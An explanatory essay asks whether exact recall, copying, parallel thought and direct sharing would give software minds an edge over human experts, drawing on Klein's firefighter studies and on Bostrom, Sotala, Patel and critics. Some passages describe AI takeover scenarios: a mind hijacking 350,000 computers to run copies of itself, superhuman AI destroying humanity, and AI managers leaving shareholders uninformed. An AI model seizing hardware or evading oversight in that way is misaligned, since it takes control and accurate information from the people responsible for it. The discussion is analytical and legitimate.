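# Perfect memory, instant copying and thought-sharing: would they give artificial minds an edge over human experts?

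## What is being compared: a human expert and a mind that runs as software

An artificial mind is a thinking system that runs as software. AI models are the existing examples, and a computer emulation of a human brain is a hypothetical one. Most writing about such minds is about whether they will reason better or faster than people. A separate question is what they would gain simply from being software. If a machine thought no better than a good surgeon or chess master, would exact recall, instant copying, directly shared thoughts and built-in tools still make it the better expert, and by how much?

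The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) includes a well-known list of advantages that digital minds could have over biological ones, and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints it. Half of the ten items concern hardware, mainly its speed. If speed is set aside, the argument depends on five capacities, most of which appear on his list in some form.

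Exact recall means retrieving stored material without loss or distortion. A phone can reproduce a contact's number digit for digit three years after it was typed in, while the phone's owner may struggle to remember his sister's number.

Copying means making a second working mind from the first, which takes some storage and a computer to run it on. Nobody can copy a pianist's mind the way a traveller who loses a laptop can load its backup onto a new machine. Bostrom contrasts copying with human reproduction, which is slow and produces children who start out helpless, with no memory of what their parents learned.

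Thinking in parallel means running several streams of thought at once. A person cannot, for example, draft two different letters at the same moment.

Direct sharing gives one mind what another has learned, with no need for lessons, somewhat as a photo taken on one phone appears on another phone using the same account. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program that synchronise periodically, so that each copy knows everything any of them learned in the past hour.

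Built-in tools, such as calculators and search programs, are joined so closely to a mind that it gets their results as easily as a person recalls the name of a familiar face. A shopper who adds up her basket on a phone has to stop, type and read the answer, while a mind with built-in arithmetic would know the total without those steps.

### What a human expert does

What these capacities would add depends on what experts already do without them. The American psychologist Gary Klein has spent much of his career on that question, and his best-known evidence comes from firefighters. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience about difficult incidents. They divided the accounts into 156 decision points, where more than one course of action was open. The officers compared options in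 fewer than 12 percent of the decisions, although the researchers had expected them to weigh two options against each other. At 127 of the points, the officer recognised a familiar type of situation and knew what it called for, and many officers did not feel that they had decided anything.

*Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting* (Klein, 1995) describes three levels of the recognition-primed decision model, which came from these interviews. In the simplest case, the expert recognizes the situation as a known type, which suggests sensible goals, cues to watch, what should happen next and a typical action. If events then go against expectation, the expert stops to look for an explanation that fits the new facts. If it is unclear whether the typical action will work, the expert imagines carrying it out, then does it, modifies it or drops it for the next idea. The expert considers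 options one at a time and takes the first that will do, without looking for the best.

The model became famous through a house fire that Klein (1998) describes in *Sources of power*. A lieutenant led his crew into a one-storey house to put out a fire in the kitchen at the back. They sprayed it twice, and both times it roared back at them. The lieutenant began to feel that something was wrong, could not say what, and ordered everyone out. Almost at once, the floor where they had been standing collapsed, because the real fire was in a basement that he did not know existed.

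He put the order down to a sixth sense, but questioning turned up a more ordinary explanation. The water should have had more effect on a small kitchen fire, the living room was too hot, and the fire was very quiet for the heat it gave off because the floor muffled it. Each observation clashed with what years of kitchen fires had taught him to expect. He gave the order because the situation had stopped matching anything he knew, without working out that there was a basement.

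The story deserves some caution, because the 1988 study describes what appears to be the same fire with a captain instead of the lieutenant and a house of two and a half storeys. There, the captain stayed behind to look for a man he wrongly believed was missing, the floor gave way in the next room, and he escaped through a window. The interview took place about ten years after the fire. Both versions include the heat, the quiet and the water that had no effect, so the central point still holds, but the case is a reconstructed memory. It is also unusual, because a failed match rather than a successful one prompted the choice in only three of the 156 decisions.

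Experts can also be right but mistaken about why. Another of Klein's cases concerns Michael Riley, the air-defence officer of a British destroyer in the Gulf War, who felt sure within seconds that a radar blip was an Iraqi missile and not a returning American aircraft. He waited about 40 seconds until a second radar gave the target's altitude, then shot it down. Riley thought the blip had been accelerating, but the recording showed no acceleration. An analyst later proposed that a low-flying missile would emerge from the radar clutter farther from the coast than the aircraft Riley was used to seeing, and that the odd starting point gave him an impression of speed. This explanation is plausible but untested, as is usual with this kind of evidence. Klein and colleagues declined to present their interviews as firm support for the model. They also studied how officers decide and did not examine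 how often the officers were right.

The model has held up better than the anecdotes it was based on. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that studies of system design, military command and the management of offshore oil installations have replicated it. Klein wrote the paper with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for documenting the errors of intuition. The two expected to disagree, but they endorsed a definition by the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon: "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." On this view, a situation supplies a cue, the cue calls up something stored in memory, and that memory contains the answer.

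Recognition only gives an expert a possible action, which the expert must then check by mental simulation. In one case from the 1988 interviews, a semi-conscious woman was hanging from the metal supports of a sign beside a highway overpass, with two firefighters holding on to her. The commander considered the standard harness, pictured his crew turning her over to fasten it, and judged the movement too dangerous. Fastening it from behind would have strained her back. A second standard strap had the same faults. He then thought of the belt that firefighters wear on ladders, which buckles from behind, and ordered that. The whole process took him less than a minute. The belt was made to fit over a heavy coat and was too big for her, so she slid out of it into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised afterwards that a plain rope, which he had never considered, would have worked.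 Perfect recall of everything on the truck might have brought the rope to mind, but he would still have had to see that it suited this woman in her position.

Both recognition and simulation develop through practice, and practice needs feedback. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2017), which draws on expertise research to estimate what AI could achieve, describes how a novice tries something, sees the result and forms a rough expectation of what will happen next time. Without feedback, people can repeat the same mistake for years. Where feedback is weak, or the available cues are poor predictors of what will happen (researchers call this low validity), long experience may leave a professional hardly better than a beginner.

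A fire at an oil pumping station, also in the 1988 study, shows how much this skill depends on the cases an expert has seen. A tank ruptured in midwinter, and the flames rose more than 50 feet. Fire chiefs from six small towns had never faced anything like it. They argued over options, took a day off to plan, and needed a week and outside consultants to contain the fire. The consultants had fought fires of that size before and saw almost immediately what to do. The chiefs were experienced, but they had no stored pattern to match, so for those first days they thought like novices.

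Passing such patterns from one person to another is slow. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first explain how. Researchers interviewed the nurses about specific cases and identified the cues they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. One of the researchers and a new colleague then confirmed the findings with nurses at a second hospital and built a course for newcomers. Direct sharing between minds would replace these interviews and courses.

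### How a present AI system holds what it has learned

A language model, the kind of AI system behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a much smaller program that does arithmetic with them. Training adjusts each weight slightly, over and over, until the model predicts text well. In ordinary use, the weights then stay fixed. What the model absorbed from its training text is spread across the weights rather than stored as a list of facts, much as a fire officer's memories of several hundred house fires merge together. The model may reproduce a much-quoted passage word for word but get an obscure date wrong.

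A model's exact storage is outside its weights. The context window is the text that a model can take into account at one time: its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has supplied. The longest windows hold several books word for word, although a model does not always make good use of them. When the conversation ends, the weights keep no trace of it. Developers therefore connect models to outside files, such as notes, databases and web pages. A passage from these files can affect the answer only after a program finds it and places it in the window. The model is a little like a temporary doctor who arrives each morning fully trained but with no memory of the ward, and works from a handover file.

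Copying such a system means copying its file of weights and loading it onto another set of chips. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which a network connection of 10 gigabits per second can move in about two minutes. Often the weights don't need to be copied at all, because one set in a computer's memory can serve many conversations at once. A copy, then, is one running instance of the model. Copies share the same weights and differ only in the text in their context windows and in the random draws used to choose among likely next words. The expensive part is the hardware that keeps all the instances running.

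The weights of a language model do not change as it runs, so an operator can save a copy by recording the text in its context window and restart it the next day from the same point. Programs also keep intermediate results computed from that text, but they can recompute them. The operator can also start ten copies from the saved point and let each try something different. The continuations will not always match, because of random draws and small rounding differences between runs. A surgeon cannot go back to the moment before an incision and try a second one. An emulated brain would be harder to save than a language model, since its connections would presumably change as it learned, and a backup would have to include them all.

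### Why chess is the usual test

Comparing experts with machines requires a measure of skill, and most professions lack a good one. Fire officers, for example, identify their best colleagues largely by reputation. Kahneman and Klein mention chess ratings, which are based on a player's wins and losses, as a rare case of a standardised measure. The study of expert recognition also began with chess. In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters quickly see the most promising moves, while mediocre players often never consider the best ones. People and programs have also played chess under the same rules for decades, and the programs differ in how much they use recognition and calculation.

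The rating system carries the name of Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master. It turns the difference between two players' ratings into an expected score, where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal players have d = 0 and an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 10^(−1)) = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Over a hundred games, that could mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws. Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten, so a lead of 800 gives about 0.99.

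After each event, a player's rating rises or falls in proportion to the gap between the actual and the expected score. The formula is an approximation, and weaker players do somewhat better than it predicts. Ratings are also comparable only within the group of players whose games produced them. The highest rating any person has reached under the international chess federation's rules is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. If a program earns a higher rating by playing other programs, the difference doesn't measure how much stronger it is than Carlsen unless enough games between programs and people link the two scales.

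## The case that recall, copying and sharing give machines a large edge

Chess ratings measure how far programs are ahead of people, but not why they are ahead or whether they would have a similar lead in medicine or engineering. Writers who expect artificial minds to have a large edge in most fields base their case on abilities that software has and brains lack. They developed the main arguments years before there were capable systems to test them on.

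Kaj Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, sorted the possible advantages into four groups: better hardware, the ability to improve oneself, better co-operation, and freedom from certain human handicaps. He counted a factor as an advantage if it would help a mind achieve its goals, and achieving goals depends on allies and resources as well as clever thinking. By that measure, a mind no cleverer than its rivals can still have an advantage because it has more copies.

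Parts of his survey concern speed and better reasoning. The human handicaps it covers include a habit of swapping a hard question for an easier one. For example, people tend to estimate how big a company will be in five years from how fast it has grown so far. A machine without that habit would think better than a person, but the question here is what software adds when the quality of thought is equal. The remaining advantages are memory, copying, co-operation, shared skills and specialised mental parts, all of which are also on the list by Bostrom that AI Impacts reprints.

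### What software might do that brains cannot

Bostrom puts human working memory, the few items a person can hold in mind at once, at four or five chunks. A chunk is a familiar pattern that memory handles as one item, such as a friend's phone number. He also cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits in the long term, or 125 megabytes, far less than a cheap phone holds. He warns that comparing working memory directly with a computer's memory chips is misleading, but claims that digital minds could have larger working memories and might then see at once what people have to work out step by step. A bookkeeper who could hold a whole year's accounts in mind, for example, might immediately see that two entries clash.

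Copying removes the need to raise and train each new worker. Sotala compares it with bringing up a child, who needs two or three decades to become productive. American parents spent an average of $216,000 to $252,000 per child over the first 18 years, whereas a copy of a digital mind costs only the hardware to run it. The copy also starts work with everything the original knew, as Bostrom pointed out in his 2009 essay *Superintelligence*.

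Copies would be useful for more than extra labour. Sotala's survey discusses a suggestion by Carl Shulman, another writer on digital minds, that an operator could save an emulated person in a rested, keen state and restore that version whenever the running one grew tired. An operator could also make thousands of copies, alter each one slightly, test them over a long period and keep only those that had improved. A human surgeon who wants to change how she makes decisions has to try the change on herself, and she can't undo it if it goes wrong.

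The argument about co-operation starts from the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 observation that large groups of self-interested people find it hard to work together even when they all want the same result, because each can leave the effort to the others. A law may help every firm in an industry, but small firms tend to let a large one pay for the lobbying, so the industry lobbies less than would suit it. Copies of an artificial mind that shared a single goal would have no reason to hold back, so they would need no contracts or supervisors to keep each other honest. Bostrom calls such a group a "copy clan".

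Copies would not automatically co-operate. Sotala notes that emulated people might co-operate no better than people do now, and a thousand copies of a selfish man could well compete with one another. The advantage would go to minds designed without self-interest, or to emulated people who accepted deletion as long as other copies survived.

If a skill can be separated from the rest of an artificial mind, one mind could learn it and pass it on as a module, without copying the whole mind. In the extreme case, a whole population could rely on a few modules for nearly everything, and each member would learn very little itself. Passing on the neonatal nurses' skill took interviews and courses, which a module would make unnecessary if that kind of skill can be separated at all.

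The last possible advantage is new mental parts. Bostrom observes that seeing feels easier than geometry homework, although seeing takes far more computation. This is because the brain has dedicated machinery for vision and none for geometry. A mind with equally specialised machinery for engineering, programming or business strategy would do that work as effortlessly as people recognise a face. Sotala's survey describes a version for software, the "codic cortex", which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had proposed in 2007. People see a blue cup as blue under yellow or red light. A codic cortex would similarly let a mind recognise that two differently written programs carry out the same procedure.

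This is the most speculative item on either list, and it does not fit neatly into a comparison of equally good thinkers. A mind with a built-in sense for code arguably does think better about code. Simpler forms, such as a calculator joined directly to a mind, fit better, because the person and the machine would reach the same answer and the machine would just need less effort.

### Superhuman skill from ordinary insight

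Sotala's 2017 paper is more useful here than a list of differences, which does not show whether any of them matters to an expert's work. Sotala starts with experts and asks which parts of their skill a machine could improve on. He treats capability as the ability to learn to predict, from a small amount of data, which actions will best serve a mind's goals.

In Sotala's account, human expertise consists of the two abilities the fire officers relied on, recognition and mental simulation. Recognition uses learned patterns to pick out the few cues that matter. AI systems trained on data also learn which features matter, so their models resemble an expert's patterns in at least that respect. Sotala granted that the models of 2017 were much more limited than human ones. His argument therefore concerns a future machine, whose patterns he assumes are about as good as a human expert's and no better.

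An artificial mind could run larger simulations than people can. According to Klein, people's mental simulations rarely involve more than about three causes, and he suspected working memory sets the limit. Computer models already handle thousands or tens of thousands of variables, but a machine that combined many different kinds of model in one simulation would probably need much more memory and computing power than they do.

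The benefit of the extra factors is harder to estimate. Sotala cites a case from Klein about Poland's change from socialism to a market economy. A professor predicted the course of the economy fairly accurately by tracking inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. Less sophisticated experts could name only inflation and unemployment, ran no simulation, and mostly predicted what their politics led them to expect. Sotala takes this as a sign that even a few more variables can bring a large gain. He finds a similar hint in forecasting tournaments, where the best forecasters probably did not weigh vastly more factors than the rest. The Polish case is thin support, because the professor presumably knew more about economies in general, and his use of a third variable may have been a result of that expertise rather than the cause of his success.

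The same case illustrates how a machine could learn from its mistakes. The professor had expected the government to close unproductive factories as ruthlessly as it had promised, but it was more cautious. Because his model was explicit, he could add the government's caution as a fourth factor next time. An intuitive forecast is harder to correct. One skilled forecaster weighed several considerations about whether Saudi Arabia would back cuts in oil production, and reported that the question "felt no-ish, 80%". He was right, but if he had been wrong, it would have been hard to tell which consideration had misled him. A machine could keep a written record of every factor and every assumed link between factors, and adjust the one that failed.

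A machine could also follow several lines of inquiry at once. Someone asking whether tests on Yasser Arafat's body would find polonium has to find out how long polonium lasts in a corpse, who could have poisoned him and whether anyone might have planted the evidence. A person takes these questions in turn while trying to keep the main one in mind, whereas a machine could give each to a separate stream of thought and use another to keep track of the whole inquiry.

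Experts need a good stock of patterns, which they acquire slowly. Sotala describes how chess players study a grandmaster's game. They guess the next move, look it up, and if the grandmaster chose differently, try to find what they missed. This work is tiring, and people can keep it up only for limited periods. A machine with enough computing power could study everything it ever observed in this way, and could study many games at once.

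The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objects that knowledge comes from interacting with the world, which takes time however fast the learner thinks. Sotala replies that records can supply feedback too, since chess players spend more time studying published games than playing live opponents. He suggests that a machine could learn about people from the many conversations online by predicting what someone will do next and checking whether it was right.

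The reply is stronger for chess than for conversation. The record of a chess game contains every move, and a program can play out the alternatives. A recorded argument between two friends leaves out most of their history, and nobody can rerun the argument to see whether an apology would have ended it. Sotala himself expects that some fields, such as physics, would probably need new experiments.

If every step of this argument holds, a machine could outperform human experts without any kind of insight that people lack. It would use the same kinds of patterns they do, but it would have more of them, run larger simulations and correct those simulations more often. Sotala calls the size of this edge unclear and gives no figure. The argument also assumes that experts fail because they can't hold enough factors in mind, rather than because they consider the wrong ones.

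### How the advantages would build on each other

The oil-tank fire, which was familiar to the consultants but new to the local chiefs, shows what sharing might add. Suppose that a thousand copies of one artificial fire officer each attended one fire a week and shared everything they learned. After a year, every copy would have the experience of 52,000 fires, including the rare ones, while a human officer may see several hundred in a career. Even if their judgement were no better than the officer's, the copies would know more than any officer ever has.

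These gains could compound. Suppose ten skills each take a hundred hours to learn. If ten people learn one skill each, every person still needs another nine hundred hours to learn the rest. Ten copies that can share directly will all have the ten skills after the first hundred hours. They can then divide up ten harder problems, each using all ten skills, while the people would need to meet and help one another. The copies can share what they learn from those problems before starting the next set. Exact recall preserves the gains, and an operator can make more copies of whichever one performed best.

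This calculation is an idealised one, because it assumes that sharing is instant and complete and that one copy's experience is relevant to another's work. It also assumes that the work can be divided. A rule that the computer engineer Gene Amdahl published in 1967 shows how much that matters. Sotala's survey applies it to the processors of a single computer, but it works equally well for copies that share a project. If f is the fraction of the work that can be divided and n is the number of copies, then

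speed-up = 1/((1 − f) + f/n)

If nine tenths of a project can be divided, ten copies finish it about 5.3 times as fast as one copy, and a thousand copies about 9.9 times as fast. No number of copies can make the project go ten times as fast, because the last tenth has to happen in sequence. Sotala notes the computer scientist John Gustafson's reply that people with more computing power usually take on bigger problems, and that the divisible part of the work is what grows. For example, a hundred copies can see a hundred patients at once, even if they may not diagnose any one patient much faster than a single copy does.

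*Superintelligence 5*, a guide written for a reading group on Bostrom's book, illustrates the difficulty with ten people who all search the internet for the same fact and find it only a little sooner than one person would. The guide also notes that a group usually spends more effort on communication than a single fast mind would. Direct sharing is supposed to reduce that effort, so people who hold this view think the benefits of copying and sharing depend on each other.

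Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that the laws of physics allow minds that copy themselves and trade experiences, and that clear superiority in one or two respects might be enough to decide a contest. Their example is the Spanish conquistadors, who defeated other societies even though their brains were no different from their opponents'.

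The comparison supports less than it seems to, because the Spanish also had the help of smallpox and many local allies. Much of the supplement's case depends on its estimate that machines could think 10,000 times faster than people. Without that speed, the remaining claim is that small advantages can accumulate when two sides compete for a long time. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how large the gap would become.

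### A company staffed by copies

Companies and universities already do some of what copies would do. They work on many things at once, keep written records and outlive their members. For these reasons, according to Sotala's survey, James Bach argued in 2010 that human organisations are themselves intelligent agents, more powerful than any individual, and that human-level AI would only add to their power. Sotala replies that organisations become less efficient as they grow, and that small groups within them often make the whole organisation serve their own interests. An organisation's members also cannot copy themselves or transfer a skill directly.

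The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has taken this line of thought furthest in *What fully automated firms will look like*, a January 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Patel assumes AI systems that can do nearly anything a person can, and describes a company where they do all the work and all the managing. He thinks people who try to imagine the effects of such systems focus too much on how clever each one will be and too little on what they could do as a group.

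Copying would justify spending far more on training. Nobody would spend ten million dollars educating one human engineer, because a single career could not repay it. Spread over 100,000 copies of an AI engineer, the same sum comes to 100 dollars each, so a firm could afford to give them far deeper expertise than any person has. It could also copy a whole team that works well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects at once.

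Patel thinks management would change even more. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot oversee some 200,000 employees himself, so he relies on filtered reports and about 30,000 middle managers. An AI chief executive could put a copy of itself in each of those posts. A central version would then take in what all the copies had learned, through written summaries, shared internal states or direct changes to its weights. Every product decision would reflect the same judgement and full knowledge of the details.

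He also expects such firms to evolve. He quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why outstanding companies do not clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answered that companies are made of people, and nobody can copy people. A company made of software could copy its best departments exactly, try variations and keep the ones that worked.

Patel is 25 percent confident that such firms will operate roughly this way, and he sees several difficulties. A planner inside a firm needs some outside measure of success, which in a market comes from profits and losses, and a very large firm can lose touch with it. His scheme stops employees from pursuing their own interests instead of the company's, but it creates a worse problem at the top, because the AI managers would know everything about the business and the shareholders almost nothing. And although one more copy would cost very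 little, he can imagine Google spending 100 billion dollars a year on computing for the central mind alone. If that is right, the advantage would belong mainly to whoever could pay for the hardware.

### What has to be true for the edge to be large

The edge depends most on hardware, and estimates of how much a mind needs differ enormously. In his survey, Sotala calculated how many copies a digital mind could run if it hijacked 350,000 personal computers, each a hundred times as powerful as those of 2012. Assuming that a mind needs 10^13 calculations per second, he got 12,000 copies. The survey also cites an estimate of 10^18 to 10^25 for an emulated human brain. At the low end of that range, all 350,000 computers together would supply about an eighth of the computing power one mind needs.

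Most of the other advantages depend on someone understanding a mind well enough to modify it. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore has argued that a mind's overall behaviour may not be traceable to the rules its parts obey. In that case, designers could still improve a mind by trial and error, but more slowly, and they might be unable to extract a single skill and install it in another mind.

Sotala points out that adding memory chips to a computer simulating a human brain would not enlarge the simulated brain's working memory. People may differ in working memory because some are better at telling what is relevant, and more storage does not provide that ability. A machine could therefore recall every document it had read and still consider only a few factors at a time.

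Minds also need a standard way of representing memories before they can swap them directly, according to Bostrom, which would rule out many pairs of AI systems and all of the first emulated brains. Sharing is easier between copies of one language model because their weights are identical, but the other copies get what one works out in a conversation only if someone sends it to them or trains it into the weights they share.

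Sotala's largest concession is that some things are hard to predict however good the mind. Weather forecasters have a limited number of measurements, and small errors in them grow as forecasts extend further ahead. Many kinds of prediction would need exponentially more measurements to look further into the future. Perfect memory or a million copies of a mind would not supply the missing measurements. Societies may be similarly hard to predict, and he accepts that no machine could plan for every possibility.

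Sotala adds that the existence of limits does not mean people are close to them, though he calls it an open question how much faster than people a machine could learn. The size of the birth canal, the energy that brain cells use and the slowness of nerve signals have all constrained the human brain, but they have no bearing on how useful more intelligence would be. It would be an odd coincidence if the benefits ran out at exactly the level biology allowed. This is a fair point about prediction in general, but it does not settle any particular field. At a fair roulette table, for example, a genius has the same prospects as a beginner. Sotala concludes that a machine could respond to events better than people do even though it could not plan them all in advance, just as a strong chess player cannot work out a whole game from the first move but still beats a novice.

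## The case that the edge is small or can be matched

In a review of *Superintelligence*, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, accepted that the digital advantages Bostrom lists might let machines outperform people, but he doubted that the lead would be decisive. He pointed out that elephants have much bigger brains than mice but aren't considered superintelligent by comparison. Squirrels are also much faster than turtles, but their speed hasn't given them power over turtles.

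*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, argues that animals are a poor guide because machines could differ from people by far more than elephants differ from mice, and in ways evolution would have struggled to produce. But the reply's main figures are about speed. It says that scientists who thought a million times faster than people could make about 115 years of progress in an hour. It gives no estimate of what memory, copying or sharing would add without that speed.

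Sceptics have two main reasons for thinking that perfect memory, instant copying and thought-sharing might give artificial minds little edge over human experts. The world may limit what any mind can predict or discover, however much it remembers and however many copies it has. People may also already have most of these abilities through their notebooks, offices and computers.

### How far ahead anyone can see

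Sotala cites Monica Anderson (2010) and the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence (2016) as arguing that past a certain point, extra intelligence brings little benefit because the world is too unpredictable. Predicting further ahead takes exponentially more computation and often exponentially more measurement.

The computation grows because the possibilities multiply with each step. Suppose each step of a negotiation could go ten ways. Two steps could then go a hundred ways, and six steps a million. A thousand copies of a negotiator could check a thousand times as many possibilities as one, but they would see only three steps further ahead.

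The measurements grow because small errors do. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every T days. If e is the error at the start and E is the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful, then

useful range in days = T × log₂(E/e)

If the error doubles every two days and starts at 1/32 of the tolerable level, the forecast is good for ten days. Extending it to twenty days requires a starting error 32 times smaller. If forecasters reduce the error by averaging independent readings, it shrinks only with the square root of the number of readings, so they would need 32 × 32, or 1,024, times as many. Real forecasting methods are more sophisticated than averaging, but they involve the same kind of trade-off.

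This argument is a serious problem for the view that software has a large edge, because copying and memory mostly multiply a mind's resources. Where the argument applies, having a thousand times the resources adds only a fixed amount of foresight.

Lawrence adds that every forecaster has to simplify the world and cannot know exactly how the simplification will be wrong. Someone predicting next year's house prices might leave out a change in the tax rules that nobody has proposed yet, and a perfect memory of every past sale would not reveal it. Beyond some point, he argues, this uncertainty dominates the forecast and more computing power does not help.

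The argument shows that there is a ceiling, but not how high it is. Lawrence largely accepts Sotala's reply that the existence of limits to prediction does not mean people are near them. He expects intelligence to level off far above the human level, and notes that machines already predict the weather far better than people do. He disagrees with Bostrom about how strange and powerful the resulting machines would be.

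Much expert work also requires predicting only a short time ahead. A fire officer needs to know what a floor will do in the next few minutes, and a nurse needs to know whether an infant is becoming ill tonight. Errors have little time to grow in such cases, so the exponential difficulty of predicting far ahead matters less. It matters most to people such as economic planners and military strategists, whose decisions depend on events years away.

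Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that people are already close to the best possible performance in some fields, because much of the remaining error cannot be removed. Their examples are forecasting political events, such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own interests. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better at either than trained people, particularly teams of people with simple automated tools. They accept that chess is different, because human limitations left machines a lot of room to do better.

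This argument is harder to answer than a general appeal to unpredictability because it concerns how close people are to the ceiling. It can also be tested one field at a time. Its claim about persuasion is narrower than it may sound, since a machine could be much better than people at winning arguments or raising money for charity without being able to talk anyone into harming themselves.

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about accuracy, copying would still be an advantage. A good human forecaster can follow perhaps a few dozen questions properly. Copies of a machine that was only as accurate as she is could follow a hundred thousand. A charity could have a forecast for every district where it works, although none would be better than hers. Whether this is a large edge over experts depends on whether we compare the quality of one judgement or the total amount of good judgement available.

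### Learning that has to wait

Bill Hibbard objects that knowledge comes from slow interaction with the world. An event may be perfectly predictable to someone with the right experience, but nobody can get that experience without waiting for it. The online essay *Limits to Learning* similarly argues that data sets a fundamental limit on intelligence, whether a mind runs on neurons or on chips. It treats the search for Einstein's genius in slices of his brain as a mistake, because the explanation does not lie in the individual.

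Many medical questions take time to answer. Doctors who want to know how many patients survive five years after a new cancer treatment have to wait five years. A thousand copies of an artificial doctor would have to wait just as long, as would a single copy with a perfect memory. They could study records of older treatments in the meantime, but those records would not contain the answer.

Copies would help a great deal when the useful experience is rare rather than slow. Suppose a surgical complication affects one patient in 10,000. A surgeon who performs 200 operations a year would expect to see it once in fifty years, longer than most careers. A thousand copies that each performed 200 operations a year would together see it about twenty times a year.

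The interaction argument is therefore strong in fields where results arrive slowly, and weak in fields where they arrive quickly but any one person sees too few of them. Many professions have both kinds of result. An architect finds out within months whether a client likes a building, but may wait decades to learn how well it ages.

Other delays come from people. A participant in *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group discussion of Bostrom's book, pointed out that an AI could not become an expert in technology, hacking or military affairs just by reading, because the sensitive information is secret and people share it only as trust builds. Exact recall helps only with material a mind has been allowed to see. The same participant added that trial-and-error projects involve outside delays that thinking cannot remove.

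MIRI's reply to Davis concedes part of this in a footnote. If a scientific breakthrough requires a huge particle accelerator, the resources needed to build it may limit progress more than the speed of thinking does. The footnote says people should not rely on this possibility, which is reasonable because nobody knows how many important discoveries are limited in this way.

### Discoveries that get harder to make

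The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, offers another reason to expect progress to slow down. He argues against the idea that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are far more intelligent than people. He does not discuss whether perfect memory would give a machine an edge in a field such as surgery, but the case for a large edge relies partly on gains that build on one another, and his argument applies to those gains.

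He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish swim in shallow water and take any bait. Later catches take hours or days, because the remaining fish are warier and live deeper. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, while growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15 percent.

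Thorstad's most relevant example is computer chips, since AI depends on them. For decades, manufacturers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. But their research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and they kept up the pace only by putting far more people and money into research.

Thorstad thinks research gets harder mainly because the easy discoveries have already been made, which would affect any researcher, human or artificial. He grants that artificial researchers might avoid a small part of the difficulty. Research also gets harder because people have to master an ever larger body of knowledge before they can add to it, and machines are very good at holding large amounts of knowledge.

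He also argues that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process, as Amdahl's rule implies for projects with a part that cannot be divided. For instance, computer scientists have worked on search algorithms for so long that there may be little left to improve. If every cycle of self-improvement depended on faster search, progress elsewhere would eventually stop helping.

Diminishing returns affect people too, so they do not by themselves narrow the gap between people and machines. They might even widen it, because cheap researchers become more valuable as discoveries get harder. An eighteenfold fall in research productivity over 43 years means that research effort had to grow by about 7 percent a year, or double roughly every ten years, to keep the same pace. A chip company that relies on people has to find, train and pay twice as many of them each decade, whereas a company that could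 copy its best researcher would need only the hardware to run the copies.

Thorstad's argument still implies a limit to what copying can achieve. If research productivity kept falling as fast as it did for chips, a workforce a thousand times larger would keep up the old pace of progress for only about another century. The copies would stay ahead of human researchers, but their lead would not grow forever.

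### What people already keep outside their heads

Lawrence thinks most comparisons between people and machines are wrong to assume that the person has only a brain to work with. He expects people to work ever more closely with computers long before anyone can emulate a brain, so any competition would be between computers and people using computers.

People have been extending their mental abilities for much longer than that. A written ledger preserves an exact record of last year's debts. A training manual lets a restaurant chain teach the same recipe in a thousand kitchens, and a law firm can assign ten people to ten parts of a case. Each is a slower version of something on Bostrom's list.

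One participant in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion suggested that most human power comes from language, writing and other ways of accumulating knowledge over generations. In their view, the capabilities of people 20,000 years ago were closer to those of chimpanzees than to those of a modern person with the internet, and changes in human intelligence cannot explain the difference. Another participant objected that Stone Age people had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees had not done. This is a good objection, and it suggests that culture built on an ability people already had.

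The argument from culture also works in favour of machines. One contributor to the same discussion argued that if people became powerful by getting better at passing on what they knew, then minds with more bandwidth, better storage and better retrieval might gain a lot. The contributor wondered why Bostrom had concentrated on individual mental skills. Someone else thought that better transmission might be approaching diminishing returns, and that the real obstacle to AI was a lack of better algorithms and theory.

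James Bach makes a similar point when he claims that organisations are already more powerful agents than individuals. A firm that hires people and runs AI systems has the strengths of both, so a new kind of digital mind would have to compete with organisations that use similar minds themselves.

Even so, organisations cannot copy skills or merge memories. A hospital can copy its records but not the skill of its best surgeon, and when she leaves, she takes most of that skill with her. When two hospitals merge, their staff still have separate memories and have to explain things to each other. Sotala's survey mentions research on "mind coalescence", the possibility that separate digital minds could merge into one. People cannot do anything close to this in meetings.

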